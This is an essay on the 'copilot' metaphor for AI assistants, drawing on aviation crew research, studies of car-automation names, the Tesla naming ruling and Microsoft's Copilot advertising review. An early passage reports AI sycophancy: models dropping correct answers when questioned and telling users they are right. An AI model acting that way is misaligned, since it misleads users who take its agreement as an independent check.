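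The difference in cause affects what a user can do. A captain who asks "Are you sure?" may bring out a doubt that the first officer already had. The same question can make an AI model drop a correct answer, so it is a poor way to check the model's answers. Inviting criticism is similarly unreliable, because the model may produce an objection only because the user asked for one. Asking for the evidence and examining it is safer.

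Sycophancy can also do more harm than silence. The KLM first officer never told his captain that they had clearance, whereas an AI model that gives in often tells the user they are right. The user may count the agreement as a second opinion.

### When a pilot cannot continue

A copilot has to notice that a colleague is sick before taking over, which can be difficult if the colleague is confused or drowsy but still upright. Rutten and colleagues cite a simulation in which the other pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice. They found that cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors were not yet as reliable as a second pilot, who can see that someone is sweating or making odd inputs and ask what is wrong.

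An AI assistant usually can't detect whether its user is ill, asleep or at lunch. It can wait if it needs approval, and otherwise it will continue working. Waiting is right for most desk work, because users don't want a writing assistant to take command when they stop typing. The assistant doesn't take over in either case, so the copilot's role as a backup has almost no equivalent in office software.

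Garmin's Autoland, approved for some small aircraft since 2020, can take over from an incapacitated pilot, choose an airport, fly there and land. It performs one predefined task and doesn't have to determine why the pilot stopped responding.

### Klein's conditions for a machine teammate

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004), the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues set out what a machine would need in order to work with people as a member of a team. Roughly, it has to:

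1. commit to the joint task and help keep everyone's understanding of it in line;
2. form an adequate picture of what its teammates intend and are doing;
3. be predictable to them, and be able to predict them;
4. accept direction;
5. make its own status and intentions clear;
6. notice and interpret its teammates' signals;
7. negotiate goals when the situation changes;
8. plan together with people;
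9. help direct attention to what matters;
10. help keep down the effort that coordination takes.

Today's AI assistants do best on the fourth condition. They also meet the second and sixth more fully than any software did in 2004, because they can often work out what someone wants from a badly worded request. The seventh, which requires negotiation, is harder, because an assistant that gives way whenever someone objects isn't negotiating.

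The last two conditions are hard to meet even for systems designed for cockpits. One pilot whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed had tried a research prototype that did not plan ahead, and said of such a copilot, "I basically would throw him out my flight deck". Another complained about systems that question everything a pilot does.

One reply to Klein is that software already monitors people well without meeting most of these conditions. A spelling checker underlines a misspelled word whether a trainee or the chief executive typed it. It works without information about what the writer intends, and the writer can ignore it without consequence. GitHub found its early model poor at reviewing code, but it now sells automatic code review as part of Copilot, and this kind of review can point out a missing check before anyone asks. Both tools compare the work with a standard that doesn't depend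 on the user's opinion.

This reply is right about narrow tasks, and it suggests a way to get AI assistants to raise more challenges. A company could have a separate tool check every outgoing quote against the price list, without showing it the conversation in which the salesperson explained why the discount was fine. Klein's conditions matter more when the work has no standard like a price list. An AI code reviewer can find a bug but may not know the customer no longer wants the feature.

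### Replacing an airline pilot with automation

Aircraft makers have proposed that one pilot could fly an airliner alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, with both present for takeoff and landing. Regulators call this extended minimum-crew operations. A later step might be to have one pilot for the whole flight. EU rules currently require two pilots on all passenger jets and on any airliner with more than nine passenger seats.

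Supporters of letting a pilot fly alone argue that automation has made aircraft more resilient and supports pilots better than it used to, according to EASA's summary of the industry's case. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that the crew can rest in turns, and the change would reduce the number an airline needs. Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?* adds that it could ease a pilot shortage. Supporters can also point out that pilots already fly alone for short periods, when a colleague goes to the toilet or takes an approved nap of up to 45 minutes.

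Rutten and colleagues tested the idea for EASA with interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments. In their version, one pilot was away from the controls for up to 150 minutes. Some results were reassuring. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just cut short a rest period. However, the returning pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, and the experiment had few participants.

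Other results were worse for the proposal. A pilot handling a medical emergency alone chose the wrong airport to divert to, and nobody corrected the mistake until the second pilot returned and the two reviewed the decision together. Earlier research suggests that people can be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, and most participants found it hard to keep to a fixed recovery period before helping. Automation might check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found no technology or procedure that could replace cross-checking by a second pilot.

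The researchers concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate that one pilot in the cruise is as safe as two, and in June 2025 EASA accepted this for today's cockpits. They did not show that the idea is unsafe. The manufacturers had not given them details of the planned systems, so they could not judge how well those systems would work. They also expected no economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, which casts some doubt on the business case.

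Pilots' unions oppose both proposals. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined their campaign in December 2026, and its release *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* quotes an ITF leader as saying "one pilot means no backup". In the same release, Jason Ambrosi, president of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), argues that two pilots check each other, share the work in an emergency and can replace each other. Unions have an interest in protecting jobs, just as manufacturers do in selling aircraft, but EASA's study supports much of this argument.

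Critics also point out that a second pilot does more than fly the aircraft. In Communications of the ACM, the researcher Sami Makaleinen describes pilots calming each other and asking whether the other heard a strange noise. The article cites Qantas flight 32 in 2010, when an engine exploded and the crew had to ignore messages from the aircraft, including advice to move fuel into damaged tanks. That flight had five pilots in the cockpit, so it is better evidence for having extra people than for having exactly two.

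Both sides can use the same facts about human weakness. Inadequate monitoring or challenging was a factor in 31 of the 37 accidents the NTSB studied, so a supporter can say the second pilot is an unreliable safeguard. But that study leaves out the flights that a second pilot saved. The evidence on fatigue is just as ambiguous. According to Daleo (2026), in *Survey*, more than three-quarters of about 7,200 pilots in a European trade union survey reported "microsleeps". Planned sleep might reduce these, but a pilot who nods off alone has no colleague there to notice. Rutten and colleagues could not say whether the proposal would leave pilots better rested.

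Goytia (2025) reports in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that EASA had already moved its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030. EASA now plans to develop "smart cockpit" technology, including systems that monitor pilots' alertness, and to use it first in aircraft with two pilots. EASA will consider whether the technology could support a smaller crew only if it proves its benefit in those aircraft. ALPA warns in its *RCO Update* (2025) that the pressure to remove a pilot has not ended.

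## What product names make people expect

A first officer checks the captain's work, while most AI assistants do little to check their users' work. That difference misleads people only if the word "copilot" makes them expect such checks or makes them less careful. Researchers could test this by giving people the same assistant under different names, planting mistakes in its answers and counting how many each group catches. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on the word "copilot", so the evidence has to come from other names and products.

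*Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (2025) compared two types of assistant, both of which it called copilots, in a spreadsheet program and the design program Figma. One carried out the whole task, and the other guided users step by step and let them choose which steps to automate. Of the 20 participants, 18 felt more in control of the spreadsheet with the guided version, and 16 felt more in control of Figma. Eleven found full automation "a gamble". The study didn't test the effect of the name, since both types shared it, but the results do suggest that what an assistant does can change its users' sense of control.

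### Names for systems in cars

The closest evidence comes from cars, because manufacturers sell similar equipment under very different names. Many new cars can keep to a lane and match their speed to the traffic. Engineers class most of these systems as Level 2 on a scale of driving automation from 0 to 5, which means the driver must watch the road and be ready to correct the car at any moment.

For *Drivers' Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation*, the psychologist Michael Nees asked drivers what 13 terms implied about who was responsible for driving. Drivers rated steering, controlling speed and monitoring separately, on a scale from 1 (entirely the human driver) to 7 (entirely the vehicle). Several terms implied a different division of work from the one in their technical definitions or in the cars that used them. Nees called these findings exploratory.

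Abraham, Seppelt and colleagues, in *What's in a Name* (2017), asked people online how much automation they expected from the names of real systems. Names with "Cruise" suggested less automation, presumably because drivers know they must stay alert with ordinary cruise control. "Assist" left people unsure whether the system was assisting the driver or the other way around. According to the Eno Center, a transport think tank, the survey had about 450 respondents, and only 13% could guess what Subaru's EyeSight did. The researchers could not draw a conclusion about "Autopilot" because too many people already knew Tesla's product.

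The same problem affects the best-known study of car names. In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group that insurers fund, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers by telephone (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a name?*). Interviewers asked each driver whether certain behaviours would be safe while a Level 2 system was on. They asked about two systems, chosen at random from five: Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, and Traffic Jam Assist, a name that Audi and Acura both used. The interviewers did not mention the brands or explain what the systems did.

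In a survey about the names of driver-assistance systems, 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel when using Autopilot. For each of the other names, 33% or fewer thought so, according to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019). Autopilot also had the highest percentage for every other behaviour in the survey. Car Throttle's *Using Names Like 'Autopilot' For Assistance Systems Is Misleading, Survey Suggests* reports that 34% thought it would be safe to make a phone call with Autopilot on, 16% to text and 8% to watch a film. Six percent thought they could take a nap, compared with 3% for the other systems.

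About 800 people answered the questions about each name, so a gap of 15 percentage points is much too large to be chance. But the gap may not be entirely due to the word. Tesla's Autopilot was already famous in 2018, and some respondents may have been repeating what they had heard about the car.

Of the five names, ProPilot Assist is the closest to "copilot", since it combines "pilot" with a word for help. Its results were much closer to those for Super Cruise and Traffic Jam Assist than to those for Autopilot, so the word "pilot" does not by itself make people think they can stop driving. *What's in a Name*, by the motoring organization AAA, found that four in ten Americans misjudge what such systems can do, based on names "like Autopilot, ProPILOT and Pilot Assist". That figure combines the three names, so it can't show whether their effects differ.

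The IIHS results also show that many people would misunderstand these systems even with better names. As many as a third of respondents thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel when using a system with one of the more modest names. Those who thought this about Super Cruise were arguably less wrong. It was the only one of the five systems that didn't warn drivers for taking their hands off the wheel, because it monitored their eyes instead.

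### From beliefs to driving

People's answers over the phone do not show how they will drive. AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) describes an on-road experiment with 90 people who had never driven a car with a Level 2 system. Half learned about a system called "AutonoDrive" from training that emphasized its capabilities and the driver's convenience. The other half learned about "DriveAssist" from training that emphasized its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both names were fictitious and referred to the same system, Cadillac's Super Cruise. Neither training contained false information or left out anything important for safety.

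After the training, the AutonoDrive group was more likely to believe the system would detect and respond to a construction worker standing in the road, although they had been told explicitly that it would not. Each participant then drove about 31 miles on a highway with a researcher in the passenger seat. The AutonoDrive group spent more time with their hands off the wheel and feet away from the pedals. They were also more likely to take five seconds or longer to respond when the system unexpectedly returned control to them. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels 440 feet in five seconds. Many of the differences in understanding between the groups remained after the drive, and some grew.

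This study is much better evidence about behaviour than a telephone survey, but weaker evidence about names, because the name and the training changed together. "AutonoDrive" with the cautious training might have done no harm. The result is most useful as a warning that a company can tell customers exactly what its product cannot do and still leave them overconfident, if everything else they hear is about what it can do. Buyers of an AI assistant are in a similar position when an advertisement promises finished work and the small print tells them to check it.

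In a German study, the effect of a name is also hard to separate from the effect of the information around it. Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users’ Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, showed 37 employees of Germany's federal road research institute short videos of dashboard displays. One group saw names modelled on carmakers' own. The other saw descriptive names, most with a short reminder of the driver's duties. The table leaves out two systems that involve a remote operator.

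| Marketing-style name | Descriptive name | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Cruise | Adaptive Cruise Control | Steer and be ready to brake |
| Premium Cruise | Assisted Mode | Supervise and correct |
| Pilot Cruise | Assisted Mode hands-off | Supervise and correct |
| Ultimate Pilot | Automated Mode | Stay available to take over |
| AI Drive | Autonomous Mode | Nothing |

The marketing-style names give few clues about these duties. A driver has to supervise "Pilot Cruise" constantly but may do something else while "Ultimate Pilot" is on. People who saw the descriptive version were right about their own role 73% of the time, compared with 50% for the other group. Six of the 19 people who saw the descriptive version could order all the names by level of automation, compared with none of the 18 in the other group. But the reminders probably explain much of the difference.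 More than half of the people who saw them used them to answer the questions, and their group was also better at ordering the systems' icons, which were identical in both versions.

The choice of name seems to matter less when people also have a definition. In *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*, Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues gave 292 people a term and a definition for each of six types of automation, asked which driving tasks they would still have to perform, and scored the answers from 0 to 4. They tried three sets of terms with the same definitions and found only marginal gains in understanding. One of the larger differences was for a car that does all the driving for the whole trip, where people averaged 3.06 when it was called "Driverless" and 2.43 when it was called "Autonomous Driving".

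The respondents were volunteers averaging over 60 years old. The definitions did not help them much either, and their average score across the six types was 2.77. Seppelt and colleagues suggest telling people only whether they are "driving" or "riding". First-time users of an AI assistant usually see a name and no definition, so their situation is closer to that of the respondents in the IIHS survey.

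### California's decision on Tesla

Regulators can act on a product name without an experiment that isolates its effect. On December 16, 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided that Tesla had broken state law by using the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" to market its driver assistance features. The department adopted the conclusions of an administrative law judge who had heard the case in July, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

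The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars for 30 days. The DMV was more lenient. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the term "autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence. Tesla stopped using the term in its California marketing in February 2026. It had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which makes it clearer that the driver must still supervise the car.

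The case concerned both the name "Autopilot" and a description on Tesla's website of a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". That description could mislead customers even without the name. The decision therefore establishes that Tesla's marketing as a whole was misleading under California law, but not how much the name contributed.

### Why copilot promises less than autopilot

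The name "Autopilot" seems to imply that users can stop paying attention, while "copilot" suggests that the user is the pilot. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* relies on this inference when it recommends the word to designers. The communications consultancy Maslansky draws the same contrast in *Is your AI communication sending the wrong signal?* (2026), quoting a warning by the US road safety regulator NHTSA that the name "Autopilot" may "invite drivers to overly trust the automation". But Maslansky offers no test of "copilot", and because it sells advice on wording, it has a reason to think that wording matters.

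"Copilot" also makes it clearer than "assist" who is supposed to be helping whom. Drivers could not tell from "assist", but nobody would expect the pilot to be the copilot's helper.

In a real cockpit, the copilot has far more discretion than the autopilot. The name "copilot" therefore suggests that a product has better judgement than one called "autopilot", even though it also suggests that users need to pay more attention.

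The two names would then lead to different mistakes. A driver misled by "Autopilot" looks away from the road, while someone misled by "Copilot" might read every draft carefully but assume that the assistant would have pointed out a missing deadline. Questions like those in the IIHS survey would detect the first mistake but not the second, so a good result for "Copilot" on such a survey would be only partly reassuring.

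A modest description can also make people more willing to accept a machine's suggestions. Syracuse University's *Sense of Autonomy Enhances Consumer Decision Making with AI* (2025) describes research by Xiong on systems that recommend products to shoppers. When a store's messages emphasized that the AI was offering help and not taking over, shoppers bought more and were more satisfied with their decisions. Laboratory experiments supported the field results. Users of an AI assistant who feel in charge may likewise accept more of its suggestions, because accepting them feels like their own decision. Xiong's work doesn't test this, since a purchase has no right answer to check it against.

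### Metaphors for AI systems

Experiments on AI systems are closer to the case of assistants than the car studies are, but none of the main ones uses the word "copilot". In an early example, *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe and colleagues told 260 people that they would be working with an AI system and described it with metaphors that suggested different levels of competence and warmth. A hidden person wrote the replies without knowing which metaphor the participant had seen, so everyone got the same human-level help.

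People who heard a system described with a metaphor that suggested low competence rated it more highly after using it, and were more willing to use it again, because it exceeded their expectations. In a separate study, however, people who had not yet tried a system were more drawn to one that sounded competent. A company therefore has a reason to choose an impressive name even if users are disappointed later.

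"Copilot" is a fairly impressive name because it refers to a qualified professional. By this reasoning, it should attract customers but lead them to judge the product more harshly once they compare it with that standard. But the finding dates from a time when software could not do the job and a person had to impersonate a capable assistant. Users in 2026 have years of experience with real AI assistants, so a name probably affects their expectations less than it would have then.

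Microsoft also calls Copilot a "companion". More recently, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) tested the effect of describing large language models this way. It also appeared at the human-computer interaction conference CHI in 2026. Some participants watched a short video that presented the models as companions, while others watched one that presented them as machines or as tools. The companion video led people to credit the models with more fully developed cognitive and emotional capacities. The machine and tool videos changed some attitudes towards the models but not beliefs about their mental capacities.

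Nine months later, the researchers ran a follow-up with 604 people to see whether the videos also affected how people used a model to look up information. The effects on how much people relied on its answers were less clear than the effects on belief. A video is a much stronger influence than a name on an icon, so the experiment probably shows the largest effect the word "companion" could have on first contact. But people see a product's name every day, and nobody has measured the effect of that over months.

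A label that sounds friendly can also put people off. In Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?*, the psychologist Harris-Watson warns that calling AI systems teammates could make employees resist the systems or feel devalued by their organization. Her recent work suggests that the label may make people less willing to work with AI agents, so employers who use it to encourage adoption may discourage it instead. We can only speculate about the effect of "copilot" until someone tests it. The name could provoke less resentment because it gives the employee the senior role, but it could also sound like a replacement to someone whose own job is to assist.

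### Wording, blame and trust

A product's name also influences how people write about it. In 2023 a Microsoft executive wrote that "Copilot promises to unlock productivity for everyone", wording that would sound odd for a spreadsheet. Petersen and Almor quote this sentence in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) as an example of agentive wording, which makes a thing the grammatical subject of an action. They asked whether such wording shifts blame from a company to its software, which would matter in disputes over who is responsible for an AI assistant's mistakes.

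The participants were students at the University of South Carolina. They read about a medical chatbot, Dr. A.I., that had recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several patients had gone to hospital and one had died. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the chatbot generated a recommendation, and the text presented it as something the company had created. The students then rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100. Of the 157 people recruited, 122 finished the study and remembered the story well enough to be included.

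The average blame ratings hardly differed between the two versions. The AI received 49.9 when the wording made it the agent and 49.1 when it didn't, and the patients received 42.8 and 42.1. The company received 72.1 and 69.3, so the students blamed it slightly more when the AI was the agent, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

Petersen and Almor point out that averages are a poor guide here because the most common rating for the AI was 0, with smaller clusters at 50 and 100. Using a statistical model that accounted for this, they found that students with little experience of AI held Dr. A.I. more responsible when the text made it the agent, while those with more experience tended to do the reverse. They had predicted that inexperienced people would be more affected, which makes the result more credible than if they had found it by searching through the data. Still, it comes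 from one small group of students, most of whom had used AI very little, and an interaction this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The result supports a cautious conclusion that wording can affect blame among newcomers.

In other studies, labels made little or no difference. *Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids* (2022) randomly assigned 494 participants to use a tool for judging medical urgency that was described as humanlike, as AI or in neutral terms. Average trust on a scale from 1 to 7 was 4.50, 4.50 and 4.51, respectively. About 78% of participants changed their judgement to follow the tool's advice, with no significant difference between the groups.

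The trial's evidence is stronger for what people said than for what they did. In the neutral group, 77.5% followed the advice. Given the margin of error, the rate with the humanlike description could be anywhere from about 70% to 87%, so a change large enough to matter could have gone undetected. A company naming a medical tool couldn't safely conclude from this trial that the name has no effect on whether patients follow the tool's advice.

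The term "AI" may itself have an effect. *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures* cites earlier research in which people thought a system was more complex when researchers called it "AI" than when they called it an "algorithm" or a "decision support system". It also compares two studies of software that screens job applicants. People preferred a human manager to the software when it was called an "algorithm", but preferred the software when it was called "AI". The studies could have differed in other ways, so the comparison suggests that the term made the difference but doesn't establish it. An experiment on "copilot" would still need to control for the rest of the label, because a person who prefers "AI copilot" to "automated assistant" may be responding to "AI".

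### One name for different products

In May 2025 the National Advertising Division, part of the US advertising industry's system of self-regulation, completed a review of Microsoft's claims for Microsoft 365 Copilot. It had opened the case as part of its routine monitoring. The review produced the only official finding about the name Copilot, and that finding has nothing to do with aviation.

Microsoft used the name Copilot for assistants in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams, and for a chatbot called Business Chat. The National Advertising Division (2025) explains that their abilities differed. Copilot in Word could create a Word document, while Business Chat could write the same text but left the user to copy and paste it into Word. Microsoft had advertised Copilot as "working seamlessly across all your data", which in the Division's view could suggest that work moved between the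 programs without such manual steps.

The National Advertising Division concluded that consumers might not understand the difference, partly because Microsoft called everything Copilot. It recommended that Microsoft clearly disclose any important limits on how Business Chat helps users, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025).

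Microsoft argued that its main audience was IT and business decision-makers, who typically went through a sales process of about nine months and could ask questions during it. The Division replied that information given later cannot correct a misleading advertisement that drew the customer in. This rule is especially sensible for AI assistants, because the employee who uses the product may never have spoken to the salesperson.

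The Division's conclusion about confusion was its own judgement. When it has no reliable evidence of how consumers understand an advertisement, it uses its expertise to put itself in their place. It had better data on whether Microsoft should have mentioned limits on the files Copilot could handle. Copilot could summarize up to 80,000 words, for example, but rewrite only 3,000. Microsoft's records showed that very few requests ran into these limits, and few customers complained about them. The Division accepted that the limits did not affect how people used Copilot.

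The Division was less satisfied with Microsoft's advertising claim that 67% of users said they were more productive after six weeks, 70% after ten and 75% after more than ten. It found that the underlying study showed what users thought about their productivity, and did not properly support a claim about productivity itself. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose the basis for it. Microsoft had already stopped using several bolder figures, including a projected return of 112% to 457% over three years. The company disagreed with some of the conclusions but said it would follow the recommendations.

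Compliance with such decisions is voluntary, and the products have changed since. But using one name for different functions has become a bigger problem. In 2025, a customer who misunderstood the name might have had to copy and paste some text, while one who now confuses Copilot's chatbot with its overnight agent could leave the agent unsupervised with the company's files.

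## Other ways to picture the same software

In *Does Ubiquitous Computing Need Interface Agents?*, Weiser (1992) compared two ways for a computer to help a pilot avoid a collision. One was a copilot that watches the aircraft's systems and calls out "collision, collision, go right and down". The other was a "simpler, better airplane", whose displays would keep the pilot constantly aware of the surrounding traffic. With that awareness, the pilot would no more fly into another aircraft "than you would try to walk through a wall".

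At an MIT event about software assistants, Mark Weiser, who ran the computer science laboratory at Xerox PARC, a research centre in California, argued that the best technology gets out of the way, as a pencil does for a writer, whereas an assistant demands attention. In his later essay *The World is Not a Desktop*, he added that even a two-person team takes time and effort to keep running smoothly. He also doubted that people know what they want and only need help getting it. He thought they muddle through and never do exactly the same thing twice.

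In his slides, Weiser conceded that an agent was the better model for some jobs, such as filtering information, and that people want a personal butler, "not just a better life".

Airliners now have both of the things he compared. Their collision-avoidance equipment shows nearby traffic on a display, and a voice tells the crew to climb or descend if another aircraft gets dangerously close. This seems right, because a display is most useful when there is time to think, and a pilot with seconds left needs an instruction.

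The same questions apply to the copilot image and any alternative to it: who is in command, what the user must know, what anyone has tested, and who checks whom. Weiser's cockpit leaves the pilot in command, and an authority can certify its displays like any other instrument. But it leaves all the judgement to the pilot, because there is no copilot to object to a bad decision.

### The head-up display

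A head-up display (HUD) shows flight information, such as the horizon and altitude, on a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight. In *Enough AI copilots! We need AI HUDs* (2025), Geoffrey Litt, a design engineer at the software company Notion, uses the display to revive Weiser's argument. He wants designers to consider AI that gives people something like an extra sense instead of someone to talk to.

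The simplest example is the spelling checker, which monitors what people write without starting a conversation. A head-up display can therefore do part of a copilot's job, and a spelling checker arguably does more of that job than many products called copilots.

Litt still thinks routine, predictable work can go to an assistant, just as pilots let the autopilot hold a steady course. But when birds disable the engines and the aircraft has to land in the Hudson River, the pilot flies by hand and needs excellent instruments.

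The aviation comparison in this argument is imprecise. Litt describes an autopilot as close to a "virtual copilot", but the airliner that landed in the Hudson in 2009 had a human copilot, and the landing supports the case for a second pilot as much as the case for good instruments. The copilot, or first officer, was flying when the birds struck. He handed over to the captain, tried to restart the engines, and called out height and speed on the way down.

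A display also helps only if the user looks at it and understands it, as China Airlines Flight 006 showed.

### One bug, found both ways

Litt's other example is a display for finding bugs. Litt (2024) explains in *AI-generated tools can make programming more fun* that he was writing an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, for the language Prolog. In Prolog, the user states facts and rules and then asks questions.

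Suppose the facts are that Ann is a parent of Bob and Bob is a parent of Cal. The rule is that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y, and Y is a parent of Z. The interpreter should return "Ann" when asked for Cal's grandparents, but it returns "Ann and Bob".

To fix this by chat, the programmer describes the wrong answer to an AI agent. The agent reads the code, changes a few lines, runs the question again and reports that the answer is now "Ann". The programmer looks over the change and accepts it.

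With a live display, the programmer steps through the interpreter's work instead. After the first half of the rule, the display shows that Y is Bob, but at the second half, Y is blank again. Without that value, the interpreter doesn't require both halves to be about the same person, so it accepts anyone who has a child. The programmer finds the code that should carry the value over and corrects it by hand.

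This grandparent bug is invented, but Litt's actual bugs were in the same part of his interpreter, the step that works out what each variable stands for. He gave the AI model Claude his code and a record of one run, and had a working display about a minute later. The display showed the goals still to be solved, the rule in use and the value of each variable, with a timeline of the whole run. Litt caught a couple of bugs immediately because he could see the variables. He then noticed a repeating pattern in the timeline and traced it to an infinite loop. An agent asked only to correct one wrong answer might not have mentioned the loop.

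The programmer is in command either way, but the display requires much more knowledge than the chat does. Someone who doesn't know how Prolog works would not realize that a blank next to Y matters. A chat can help that person, although they will have to take the fix largely on trust.

The display also needs checking. Litt never read its code, and no airline would fly with an instrument built in a minute and never inspected. The risk was small because he could compare the display with the original record of the run. But if it had shown the wrong value for Y, he would have searched for the bug in the wrong place.

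Litt built this display in 2024, when he thought many programming tasks were too hard for AI models. Agents have since become much better at fixing bugs and checking their own fixes, which weakens the case for doing the work by hand. Litt (2026), in *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, replies that people need to understand a program for more than checking it, because otherwise they will also struggle to think of what to do with it next. He now has an agent explain each change and give him a five-question quiz, and he doesn't send code to colleagues until he passes. This is a good argument for someone who will work on the program for years, but it matters much less for a script that will run once.

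### The tool

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, wants designers to stop treating computers as teammates, partners or collaborators. Shneiderman, in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from the book *Human-Centered AI*, gives three reasons:

- Computers cannot be responsible for anything, legally or morally.
- Designers who imitate people neglect what computers do best. One team had a rescue robot describe in text messages what its camera was "seeing", when a photograph would have told the operators more in less time.
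- The creative force in science and art comes from people, however powerful their equipment.

Shneiderman prefers to call such systems "supertools", like microscopes and bulldozers, or "tele-bots", which people control from a distance. One example of a tele-bot is the da Vinci surgical robot, whose instruments a surgeon guides from a console.

The argument from responsibility is the strongest of the three because it doesn't depend on what machines can do, whereas the argument from creativity gets weaker as they improve. But responsibility doesn't settle whether to picture the software as a tool or a copilot, since a captain is responsible for the flight even when the first officer is flying.

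*Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (McCarthy, 2024) collects other researchers' objections. Some say that Shneiderman's side confuses a machine that works as part of a human team with one that is as capable as a human teammate. They point out that people have long worked with dogs. A search dog can smell what its handler cannot, and nobody expects it to be human or to be responsible for the search. Critics also complain that the usual examples of supertools, such as digital cameras and satellite navigation, do much simpler work than people want AI to do.

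The information scientist Chirag Shah, who also dislikes the phrase "human-AI collaboration", raised a sharper objection in correspondence reported in *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models* (Shneiderman, 2026). Shneiderman had written that any computing machine is "just a tool (or a supertool)". Shah agreed about what AI is, but replied that a hammer, unlike AI, doesn't change what its users believe they know, reduce their motivation to learn or obscure who is accountable. Shah thought "supertool" captured this difference better, but it is hard to see how, since a tool can be extremely powerful, as a bulldozer is, without changing what anyone believes.

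The tool image can also make people less careful. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on working with AI, associates supertools with control and predictable results, and teammates with automation bias. But hardly anyone checks a calculator's sums, and someone who thinks of an AI assistant as a kind of calculator may not check its answers either.

The image does lead to some useful designs. Shneiderman proposes adding a panel of options to the empty box where users type a request. They could tick a goal, a style, a tone and a format, and see possibilities they might not have thought of. Shneiderman writes that ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles and that most users don't know about them. The panel would also remind users that they made the choices. It wouldn't help them judge the result, since ticking "Academic" doesn't ensure that the sources exist.

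### The delegate

An AI agent that works for hours by itself is hard to think of as a simple tool like a hammer. The user gives it a task, leaves, and later reviews the result, much as a client does with a contractor. Work is "increasingly about assigning work to agents", according to a description, quoted in Making Science Public, of a forthcoming book by management professor Ethan Mollick.

*Code like a surgeon* (Litt, 2025) compares the programmer to a surgeon rather than a manager. A surgeon does the operation while a support team handles the preparation and paperwork. Litt keeps the design work, watching the AI closely when he uses it there, and hands over secondary tasks that can run over lunch or overnight. These include writing documentation, fixing clearly specified bugs, and making a first attempt at a big change, which he may throw away.

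The comparison with surgery comes from *The Mythical Man-Month*, a 1975 book on software projects by Fred Brooks, who credited the idea to Harlan Mills. The surgeon's team includes a "copilot", a human programmer who could do any part of the surgeon's job. That made Brooks's copilot much closer to a first officer than GitHub's 2021 product was.

In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) compared delegating work to an agent with using a copilot. They recruited 20 students who used GitHub Copilot every week and had never used a coding agent. Each student spent 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with an agent called OpenHands, working on tasks that existing agents had failed to solve alone.

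| | GitHub Copilot | OpenHands agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done correctly | 25% | 60% |
| User's own time per correct task | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Total time per correct task | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

The agent needed less of the students' attention, but it saved them no time overall unless they did something else while it worked. Just over half said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, although the difference was not statistically significant. One complained to the agent that they "did not expect 10 files to be created". Another said that using it "was like autopilot". Although the agent did better, the students on the whole didn't want to switch to it.

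The study is small, and its models date from the spring of 2025, so its success rates are a poor guide to current products. The loss of understanding is more likely to persist in newer products, because it comes from the user's absence as well as the agent's mistakes.

Picturing the software as a delegate makes it clear that the user isn't doing the work and has to describe the task well. It obscures the fact that the user often can't see what the agent is doing or stop it while it works. It also suggests protections that don't exist. A homeowner can ask to see an electrician's licence and can sue if the house burns down, but an AI agent has no licence and cannot pay for damage, and under Microsoft's consumer terms the user bears the consequences.

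The comparison supports the pauses that Mitchell and her co-authors want in an agent's work, since a sensible client inspects the wiring before the builder closes up the wall.

### What each image suggests

| Image | Who is in command | What the user must know | What someone has tested | Who checks whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | The user | Enough to judge a colleague's work | The colleague and the equipment | Each checks the other |
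| Head-up display | The user | How the task works | The instrument | The user checks the work, using the display |
| Tool | The user | How to handle the tool | The tool, for its purpose | The user checks the result |
| Delegate or contractor | The user, before and after the work | What a good result looks like | The contractor's skill | The user checks at the end |

All four images suggest that someone else has already tested the software. Cockpit instruments are certified, a hammer's maker knows what it is for, and a contractor has references, but a general-purpose AI assistant has no equivalent.

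The copilot is the only image in the table that clearly implies the assistant will act as a check on the user, though most current assistants do little of this.

### Doing the task for users or with them

Chen and colleagues found that people got more done when software did the work for them. *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* found the opposite, and most users in that study felt more in control with step-by-step guidance than with full automation.

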